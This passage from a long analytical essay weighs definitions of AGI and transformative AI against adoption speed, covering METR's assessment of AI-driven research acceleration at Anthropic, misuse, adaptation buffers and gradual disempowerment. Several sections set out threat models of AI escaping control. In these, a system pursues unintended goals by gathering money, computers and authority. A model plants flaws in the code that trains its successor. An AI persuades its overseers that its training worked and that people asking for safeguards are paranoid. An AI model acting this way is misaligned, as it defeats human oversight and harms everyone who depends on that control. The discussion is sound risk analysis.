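In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to connect capability to the economy more directly. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. The median in his simulations was about three years.

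"Readily" means that it would be profitable for organisations to make the engineering and workflow changes that the AI needs, and that they could make those changes within a year if they treated them as a priority. Automating a task readily also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. AI can meet the definition even if no organisation actually makes the changes.

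Still, Davidson's definition is only partly neutral. For example, Ana and Ben might disagree about how long a determined insurer would need to connect an AI system to claims records held in four old databases. Ana thinks it would take eight months, and Ben thinks it would take three years. They agree about how well the AI handles claims once it has the records, but under the definition, Ana must say that the AI can readily automate the work and Ben must say that it can't. The definition is therefore neutral about delays that occur because firms have other priorities, but not about delays that occur because integration is difficult, which many people who expect slow diffusion have in mind.

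Factory electrification shows how much difference this can make. If David and Wright are right that scrapping serviceable factories was unprofitable before the 1920s, electric motors could not "readily" have driven each machine until then. Decades that historians usually call slow diffusion would count as time before the capability arrived. A forecaster who starts from the date when AI can "readily" do office work and adds twenty years for reorganisation might be counting some of the same delay twice.

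Davidson also infers capability from use. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he suggests that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. This inference holds only if firms quickly automate what they readily can. Ben would say that the market might be small because firms had barely started using AI. Davidson uses the linking premise in reverse, treating low use as a sign of low capability, much as Patel does when he argues from how little companies spend on AI.

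The model leaves out lags between developing AI and deploying it, and Davidson adjusted his probabilities by eye to allow for this and other limitations. A definition could keep his link to the economy but replace "readily" with a stated amount of work. A forecast might then give the share of tasks that AI can do with no changes to a firm's systems, the share after a month of changes, and the share after a complete rebuild. Ana and Ben might still disagree about which tasks belong in which group, but readers could see that they disagreed about integration.

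### What do tests of the mind leave out?

More recent definitions test cognitive abilities instead of jobs, so integration doesn't affect whether a system qualifies. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weighted at 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later.

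Changes in offices could not alter these scores, and the researchers say that their measure doesn't directly predict automation or economic diffusion. They give other milestones separate names. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, while "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, "rendering human labor economically obsolete". That last phrase describes an economic effect, which could be either a requirement of the definition or a prediction of what would follow from the capability. If it is a requirement, a system that employers never used would not qualify.

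This neutrality makes the total score a poor guide to how useful a system would be at work. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it cannot form long-term memories. An office might get more use from a system with a lower total score and a better memory.

How researchers combine scores also matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies different averages to the same kind of results. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four subjects and zero in culture. The ordinary average is 80. The paper gives the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, as 6.3. (A true geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation must replace the zero with a tiny positive number.) Both averages are neutral about adoption. Choosing between them means deciding how far strength in one area makes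 up for weakness in another, which in many jobs is not very far.

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has similar limits. It proposes comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties. The 2023 framework compared systems with adults who had the relevant skill, whereas the newer one would use a sample representing adults with at least an upper secondary education. Beating the median member of that sample at reasoning is some evidence that a system could learn bookkeeping, but it doesn't show that the system can keep a firm's books. Burnell and colleagues say that developers also need to test systems on the workflows in which they will operate, and that such tests can help predict economic impact, citing the Remote Labor Index as an example.

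The Remote Labor Index may be a good compromise. Its projects are real enough to interest a business, but an agent's score doesn't depend on how many businesses have hired it. Freelance projects are also fairly self-contained, so the index leaves out much of the integration that Ana and Ben disagree about.

Neutral definitions can still contradict each other. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that performance-based definitions supported the claim, but definitions based on cognitive profiles or on how efficiently a system learns did not. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions by himself,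 so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding. But it does show that people who agree about adoption and about what a system can do may still need to decide which capabilities they care about.

The measure at the far end is the Legg–Hutter score, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses as its formal basis for progress in AI. This hypothetical score is a system's expected performance across all computable tasks. It does not depend on how quickly employers adopt AI. But most computable tasks interest nobody, so a ministry could not tell from a doubling of the score which jobs, if any, were at risk.

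### Transformative and prepotent AI in separate statements

A forecaster can avoid the assumptions of an impact-based definition and still make claims about society if she defines the system by its capabilities and states her other claims separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because one is predicting a capability and the other an effect. Separate claims can also cover who has access, how far use has spread and whether anyone could reverse the effect.

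The table rewrites "transformative AI will arrive in the early 2030s" in this way. The thresholds and dates are examples, and all the dates are in one row.

| | Statement | Who disputes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do the tasks behind most of the jobs of 2016, unaided and at a similar cost. | Both camps accept that this may happen. Normal-technology writers doubt that a laboratory could achieve it without long experience of real work. |
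| Access | Firms can buy the AI, and the law allows it to do most of those jobs without human approval. | Normal-technology writers expect, and want, many limits to remain. Those who expect rapid change think the limits will weaken. |
| Extent of use | AI does at least half the work in those jobs. | Normal-technology writers expect people to keep much of the work of control. |
| Effect | Life changes as much as it did in the industrial revolution. | Given such wide use, neither camp has much reason to deny it. |
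| Reversibility | No group could undo the change in practice. | The camps disagree mainly about how early this becomes true. |
| Time | The capability arrives by 2032, the use by 2037 and the effect by 2042. | Normal-technology writers reject the dates for use and effect. Those who expect rapid change mostly argue about the first date. |

Only the first statement is part of a neutral definition. The others are predictions, and each needs its own evidence. Benchmark results support the capability statement, but the two five-year intervals depend on evidence about how quickly organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much more of the table if it had no dates.

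"Prepotent AI" comes apart differently. The statements below describe one way in which a system could meet Critch and Krueger's definition.

| | Statement | Who disputes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can do research and engineering better than all the world's experts together. | Normal-technology writers doubt that improving a system's design is enough to achieve this. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to lead to it. |
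| Access | The system has, or can obtain, the computers, money and equipment it needs. | This is a central dispute. Normal-technology writers think people can withhold these things, and their opponents think a system this capable could get them. |
| Extent of use | At least one copy is running, perhaps only inside the company that built it. | Neither camp needs to dispute this, but they disagree about how dangerous it would be. |
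| Effect | The system transforms the Earth at least as much as humanity has. | Normal-technology writers deny that this would follow from capability alone. |
| Reversibility | Nobody could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone agreed to try. | This is the other central dispute. |
| Time | The transformation becomes unstoppable within a year of deployment. | The original definition has no deadline, so anyone who wants one has to defend it separately. |

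The extent of use hardly matters here, and slow adoption by insurers and hospitals would be no objection. The dispute is about control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They add that their arguments about safety and economics overlap so little that a reader could coherently accept one set without the other. The same is true of these two tables, since someone could expect offices to take thirty years to reorganise and still think a prepotent system is possible.

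### When is a realised-effect definition the right choice?

A neutral definition would be unsuitable for questions about what happened. An economic historian who wants to know when electricity transformed American manufacturing needs to look at factories and their output, not at when somebody first built an adequate motor. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that to change society, a general technology must also improve over time, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary innovations. Historians can establish the last two only by studying how the technology was used.

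Governments can also base some policies on effects that have already occurred. A programme to support displaced clerks could begin when clerical employment falls by a set amount, and the government would not need to decide whether any system is AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that labour and education policy can follow economic changes, while safety measures should respond to capabilities, because some capabilities can be dangerous before they are widely used.

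Impact-based definitions also suit forecasts about growth. The same publication notes that forecasters often take transformative AI to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, it would instead grow by 30%, and output would double in less than three years rather than about 23. Davidson considered measuring AI's progress by growth rates but saw that capabilities might increase explosively while bottlenecks held back GDP. That is a serious drawback for tracking capabilities.

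A definition's dependence on adoption speed is no drawback if Ana and Ben want to bet on whether world output will grow by 30% in any year before 2045. They expect different outcomes because they expect different adoption lags, and official statistics can show who was right. They would only have to agree beforehand on which statistics to use and whether to count growth from other causes, such as recovery from a war.

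## Which dangers do not wait for economy-wide adoption?

How many people or organisations would have to use AI before it caused a particular harm depends on how that harm would happen. Most office workers can lose their jobs to AI only if thousands of employers hand over the work, so those job losses can't happen faster than offices reorganise. But a single gang using one model might shut down a hospital's computers.

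| Danger | Who has to use AI | Fewest users needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mass loss of office jobs | Employers in most industries | Thousands of firms |
| AI research that moves too fast to oversee | An AI company | One |
| A small group taking or entrenching power | A government, an army or a faction within one | One |
| Cyberattacks and biological attacks | Attackers | One group |
| An AI system escaping human control | The company or agency running it | One |

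These harms become possible once a single person uses the AI, but other obstacles may remain. For example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, however good the AI's advice is.

### AI research inside AI companies

An AI company can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside the company knows about it. The AI Futures Project argues that concerns about slow diffusion mostly don't apply here, because AI companies are lightly regulated, very good at using AI, and free to use their latest models immediately. The adoption lag might be a few weeks. If the model speeds up the company's research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further, even without adoption in other industries.

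Faster research is dangerous indirectly, because it leaves less time to find each model's flaws before the next one arrives and because governments may not know what the unreleased models can do.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

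The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

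METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be roughly 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

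### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on how efficiently the training uses that computing. Better research improves only the efficiency. Call the old growth rate of training compute *c* and the old growth rate of efficiency *s*, so that progress used to run at *c* + *s*. To double this while *c* stays the same, efficiency has to grow at

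2(*c* + *s*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*,

which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. If compute used to contribute between half as much as efficiency and the same amount, efficiency must now grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as their labour. Under that assumption, efficiency growth rises with the square root of labour, so making efficiency grow 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

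The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. For efficiency to grow 2.5 times as fast, labour must rise about sixfold on Cotra's assumption, less than fourfold if labour's weight is 70%, and about 21-fold if it is 30%.

Cotra concludes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same model gives some reason for doubt, because if a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the rate of progress, the supply of computers is already holding research back a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the part readers would most need to see, the analysis of bottlenecks.

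### A threshold that includes expectations

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a further amendment on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true,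 since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is going.

Like "transformative AI", the threshold is defined by an effect, but this effect has a stated size and happens inside a single company, so nobody needs to forecast how fast insurers will reorganise. Because the threshold includes expectations, Anthropic can act before a doubling shows up in its data, when acting is most useful. But the trigger then depends on the company's own forecast, and outsiders have little to check it against.

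Even so, the warning may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The reply about outside bottlenecks

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept METR's estimate and still expect slow effects. Their original essay, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, says their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". This is because they think benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, which still has to wait for people outside the laboratory.

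The argument that adoption takes time is a strong reply to forecasts of rapid growth or mass unemployment, but it is much weaker against dangers inside an AI company. A laboratory that lets an unreleased model write and run its research code has deployed it, though to very few users. If the model plants a flaw in the software that trains its successor, the flaw could do harm without any customer buying anything, and regulators may not find out in time. The relevant bottlenecks are the company's own reviewers and security staff, who may be under pressure to keep up.

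Kapoor and colleagues have a better reply about research itself. They think most measurements of self-improvement use tasks where a computer can easily check success, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. Their own evidence is that expert reviewers rejected papers by AI agents, and METR has now provided some support for it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's "time horizon" measurements, which rate models by how long the tasks they can complete would take people. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also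 reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Success is hard to reward when it is vague or takes years to show, as when a researcher picks a new direction. This is a reason to expect models to be worse at such work than at coding and mathematics, though it doesn't prove that the gap will last.

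These results don't contradict METR's estimate of a doubling, which concerns well-specified tasks. Most likely, people at Anthropic choose what to work on and AI does much of the rest. Evidently that can speed up research a good deal. But if AI keeps getting faster while people still make the choices, those choices will become the bottleneck, as human review did at the software company that doubled its pull requests. Runaway acceleration probably requires AI with good research judgement, which the public models of late 2026 don't seem to have. METR's update covered only public models, so it is weaker evidence about the models companies use internally.

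### Governments and armed forces

Power usually depends on the cooperation of many people. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to guard the ministries, officials to keep collecting taxes and police to arrest opponents, and any of them can refuse. AI that did much of their work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation the president needed. Only a few ministries and military units would need to adopt it, even if the rest of the economy did not.

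A government could also use a system that almost nobody else could afford. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) describes a hypothetical AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. No firm would replace a clerk with it, but many governments and some companies could pay about $365 million a year for it to advise a political faction. Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages clause would not count this system as transformative, because it costs far more than the people it could replace. A neutral capability definition can therefore miss a dangerous system if it requires the AI to be cheap enough to replace workers.

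Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still strike back. In Rodriguez's podcast episode, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss the worry that advanced AI could help a state find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. A state that could do this might be able to coerce its rivals without using a weapon. They treat it as an open question whether AI will give states this ability. If it does, only one country's armed forces would need to adopt it for the danger to arise.

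An AI capability that needs few adopters can still face many obstacles. A disarming strike would take sensors as well as software to find every missile, and somebody would have to build the weapons to destroy them all. An attacker who missed one submarine could lose several cities, so a sensible commander would want extremely good evidence that the system worked. Commanders could not collect that evidence the way hospitals can, from thousands of patients, because there is no safe way to rehearse a disarming strike.

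The AI Futures Project offers some early evidence that the key actors are interested in AI. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the group's scenario. In a survey of government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week. This is evidence of access and frequent use, but it doesn't show that departments have reorganised.

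Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That could offer some protection against a would-be autocrat, because opponents would have good AI too, although they might lack the computers to run much of it. Kokotajlo suggests the opposite possibility, a cold war in which the great powers keep most of the best AI research off the market. World output would then grow much more slowly than it could, because governments would be hoarding the technology. An economist would observe slow diffusion in that world, but it would result from concentrated power and offer no protection from it.

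### Attackers and defenders

Misuse needs very little adoption, and slow diffusion can make it worse because defence needs a great deal. A hacker can try a new model on the evening it comes out, without a compliance review, and can try another target if the attack fails. The defenders include every hospital, water company and town council with a computer network. Many run old software, and some can't switch it off to fix it.

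Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse as a question of whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, regardless of how fast it spreads. But the answer depends partly on which side adopts the tools and precautions sooner.

Even if the economy as a whole adopts AI slowly, some defenders could still act quickly. For example, software companies can send fixes to millions of machines overnight, and a bank with much to lose may install them the same day.

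### Adaptation buffers

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) considers how to help defenders keep up. Toner accepts that AI may soon help terrorists or criminals do enormous damage, but rejects the usual remedy of keeping dangerous models out of their hands indefinitely.

The problem with that remedy is that matching any particular level of ability gets much cheaper over time, even though training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year. Toner thinks that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. To guard against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, the authorities would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking,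 until anyone with a large enough garden came under suspicion.

Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer to prepare. This is the period from when a leading company has an ability, or clearly foresees it, until the ability is available to almost everyone. During this period, we know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Electricity companies could train their staff and rebuild their defences, and software firms could use the newest models to find and fix flaws. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as illustrations and leaves recommendations to specialists.

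A buffer gets longer if companies delay the open release of new abilities or researchers foresee them earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

How much a buffer helps depends on how fast defenders act. Suppose 20,000 organisations use software with a flaw that AI can exploit, and each month a tenth of those still exposed fix it. About 10,600 would still be exposed after six months, and about 5,600 after a year. If a fifth fixed it each month instead, about 5,200 would still be exposed after six months. So even a short buffer can be valuable if somebody has organised the repairs in advance.

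A buffer can also fail. Toner's examples are a new technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and infrastructure operators who find it extremely hard to change their security practices. Illicit access to commercial models might be another. Buyers of such access wouldn't have to wait for a cheap copy, so the buffer for abilities in models already on sale could end well before an equally good open model appeared.

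Toner also doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced very fast and society faced several new threats within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. If METR is right about Anthropic, that possibility deserves more weight now than it did in 2025. Toner does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape control. People have no experience of adapting to machines cleverer than themselves, though they have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools.

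### Disaster before growth

Economic growth may be a very late warning of all these dangers. Kokotajlo argues that planning should focus on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It may come well before any disaster, and it is more likely to be a period than a single day. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance it will come years before world output starts to grow unusually fast.

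Growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI, but perhaps of different abilities and after different delays. Suppose AI becomes able to speed up growth in year *G* and needs *g* years of adoption before it does so. Suppose it becomes able to cause a point of no return in year *P* and takes *p* years to cause one. The point of no return comes first if

*P* + *p* < *G* + *g*.

For example, AI might be able to transform offices in 2030, but if offices took twenty years to reorganise, growth would not take off until 2050. A system able to seize control might not exist until 2038, but if it needed only two years to do so, the point of no return would come in 2040, while productivity growth was still disappointing. If offices needed only five years to reorganise, growth would take off in 2035 and give everyone some warning.

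Slow diffusion makes *g* larger, so by itself it makes the dangerous order more likely. It helps only if whatever slows the offices down also slows the dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the same safeguards would slow both, since people would refuse to give an untrustworthy system power. Kokotajlo thinks *p* could be short because an AI system might only have to persuade the people in charge that its training had worked and that those asking for more safeguards were paranoid, which plenty of respectable people would be saying anyway.

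Other routes don't require an AI system with aims of its own. Leaders of a company or government project might dismiss the risks and use AI to win the argument. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safety measures. Or AI might help someone cause a catastrophe directly. Kokotajlo estimates that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth.

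The historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. Kokotajlo thinks it was too late by then for other peoples to do much about it, yet world output seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity. The industrial revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

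The comparison is suggestive but loose. Old World diseases, for example, contributed greatly to the conquest of the Americas, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that world population figures suggest growth was already speeding up by 1700, and that data for individual countries would be more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, since it will presumably speed up there first, but thought most of the argument still held.

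A more serious objection is that there are far more ways to make money with AI than to take over the world, so we should see some extra growth first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could easily include enough of the skills AI would need to bring about a point of no return. That is possible, but the 30% is a guess, and no one has a good list of the skills. More usefully, he concedes that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than growth, because investors can respond to abilities before the economy does.

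The essay was partly a criticism of Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, "assuming that it is used everywhere" it would be profitable. This is a conditional-effect definition, so slow adoption does not delay the date at which AI meets it. But it excludes Kokotajlo's example of a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, because hardly anyone could use it profitably. Such a system might still be clever enough to neutralise its opponents.

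A realised-effect definition does worse. In the earlier example, a thirty-year adoption lag reduced the chance of the realised effect by 2036 to zero. A minister who read "no chance of transformative AI by 2036" might sensibly put off preparing for it, even though there was a 50% chance that somebody would have the capability by then. Using the word "transformative" correctly would make danger seem further away than it is, whereas the critics worry that the word makes change seem too close.

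We could watch growth statistics, but nobody can observe Kokotajlo's alternative, a point of no return, when it happens, and people might disagree about it for decades afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody can recognize AGI until afterwards, and their complaint applies at least as strongly to a point of no return. The concept is therefore more useful for describing what to avoid than as something to measure.

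### The argument without the word

The argument that a company could lose control of its AI before the economy changes does not require the term "transformative". The dates in the argument are only examples.

1. By 2030, an AI company will have systems that can do most of its research, including choosing what to work on.
2. The company will use them for this within months, whether or not other firms have adopted AI.
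3. By 2032, that research will produce systems better than any group of people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.
4. At least one of these systems will have a goal its developers did not intend, and will seek money, computers and authority to pursue it.
5. **Such a system will get enough of these things that nobody can take them back, even if people try to limit its access. (The normal-technology view rejects this premise.)**
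6. This will happen before enough firms have reorganised around AI to raise economic growth noticeably.

So people will lose control of AI before growth gives any warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt premises 1 and 3, because they think AI must learn many skills through slow contact with the real world. But they say their view would hold even if AI methods improved much faster, so premise 5 is the one they have to reject. They reject it because they expect people to withhold power from such a system. By contrast, much of the support for premise 6 comes from their own evidence that firms reorganise slowly.

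METR's findings at Anthropic support premise 2 and make premise 1 somewhat more likely, though the useless test designs are evidence against premise 1 coming true very soon. Neither these findings nor surveys of offices are much help in judging premise 5. To test it, researchers would have to give capable systems a reason to get past their restrictions and measure how often they succeed while people try to stop them.

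## How do the risk arguments run if transformation takes decades?

Slow adoption gives little protection against dangers that need only a few users. Other dangers grow with use and could take a generation to develop. A country might spend thirty years handing its offices, courts and newsrooms over to AI. Even if each step made sense to the people who took it, citizens could end up with little influence over these institutions.

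### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if no AI system ever sought power. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people's work and thought.

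If AI takes over the work and much of the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikers have no leverage over an employer that doesn't need them, and shoppers without wages have less say in what companies make. Where incentives already favour harmful products, AI may respond to those incentives more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also makes the others worse, for example when rich companies lobby for weaker laws. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They would count that as an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

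Governments are the clearest case. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend the vote. It also needs police and officials, who can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for policing would have fewer reasons to care what its citizens wanted and fewer employees who could refuse orders.

The best evidence for this comes from "rentier states", which fund themselves with oil or similar income instead of taxes. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them. Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, though, so we can't learn from either Norway or the rentier states how a government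 would act if it needed its people for almost nothing.

The economic evidence is also mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of US output has gone to workers for over a century. This shows how much the economy depends on them, but also that automation has not reduced their share. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to others, whereas AI might do those other tasks too. This is a prediction about AI's capabilities, and the small effects of AI on work so far can't confirm it.

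A slow loss of influence might not feel like a loss. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. One could turn into the other. Suppose output grows by 3% a year while labour's share falls from 60% by one percentage point a year. If output starts at 1, total pay after *t* years is

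(0.60 − 0.01*t*) × 1.03ᵗ.

Total pay rises for 26 years, to about 22% above its starting level, even though labour's share has fallen to 34% by then. Pay then falls, and by year 44 it is below its starting level. A politician who watched only pay would see no problem for the first 26 years. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar chart, in which wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete.

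### Would people let it happen?

People who notice the problem may use one institution to restrain another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens can afford food, but they depend on the government for their living, and it no longer depends on them for revenue. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they read.

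Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers, with each change reinforcing the next and hardly anyone pushing back. But English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier protesters were.

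Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese government can control deployment more tightly, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness seems unlikely. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to redirect or stop its development.

This is a good objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a government may end up stronger after suppressing a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. Resistance is most likely to work while employers and governments still need the people resisting, but at that stage the losses are smallest and the fewest people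 see a reason to protest.

Differences between countries help only if cautious countries can stay cautious. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that give up some of AI's economic benefits will fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in countries whose people have the least influence. RAND describes a more hopeful possibility, in which early adopters suffer costly disruption and are overtaken by firms or countries that adopt AI later and manage the risks better. Slow diffusion makes this more plausible because it gives late adopters time to learn from early adopters' mistakes.

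### Slow decline and sudden collapse

A gradual process can still end in a sudden collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the total may do a great deal.

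Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made it hard to agree on facts, and governments watch almost everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society that didn't already have these problems might have got through the same blackout.

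The argument is that a disruption begins in one place, spreads through connected systems and combines with other disruptions, and that past some threshold even a small shock can cause a very large change. This argument rests mostly on analogies. One failed power station can overload others, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. These cases show that connected systems can fail in cascades, but not that AI is bringing whole societies close to a threshold.

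Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites Covid as a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years and the same connections helped researchers share data and companies distribute vaccines.

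Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and to simulate how the harms might combine. That is sensible advice, but we still have little idea how likely the catastrophe is.

Backup power and better computer security might prevent the blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario. They wouldn't help the citizens in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, whose government no longer needs them, because that scenario involves no attack and perhaps no crisis. Neither scenario has to happen by a particular date. The time axis on Kasirzadeh's chart has no units, so slower adoption would delay her example without refuting it.

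Narayanan and Kapoor also pay more attention to slow harms than to a sudden takeover. They expect AI's downsides, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies. They consider these harms very serious but unlikely to be existential.

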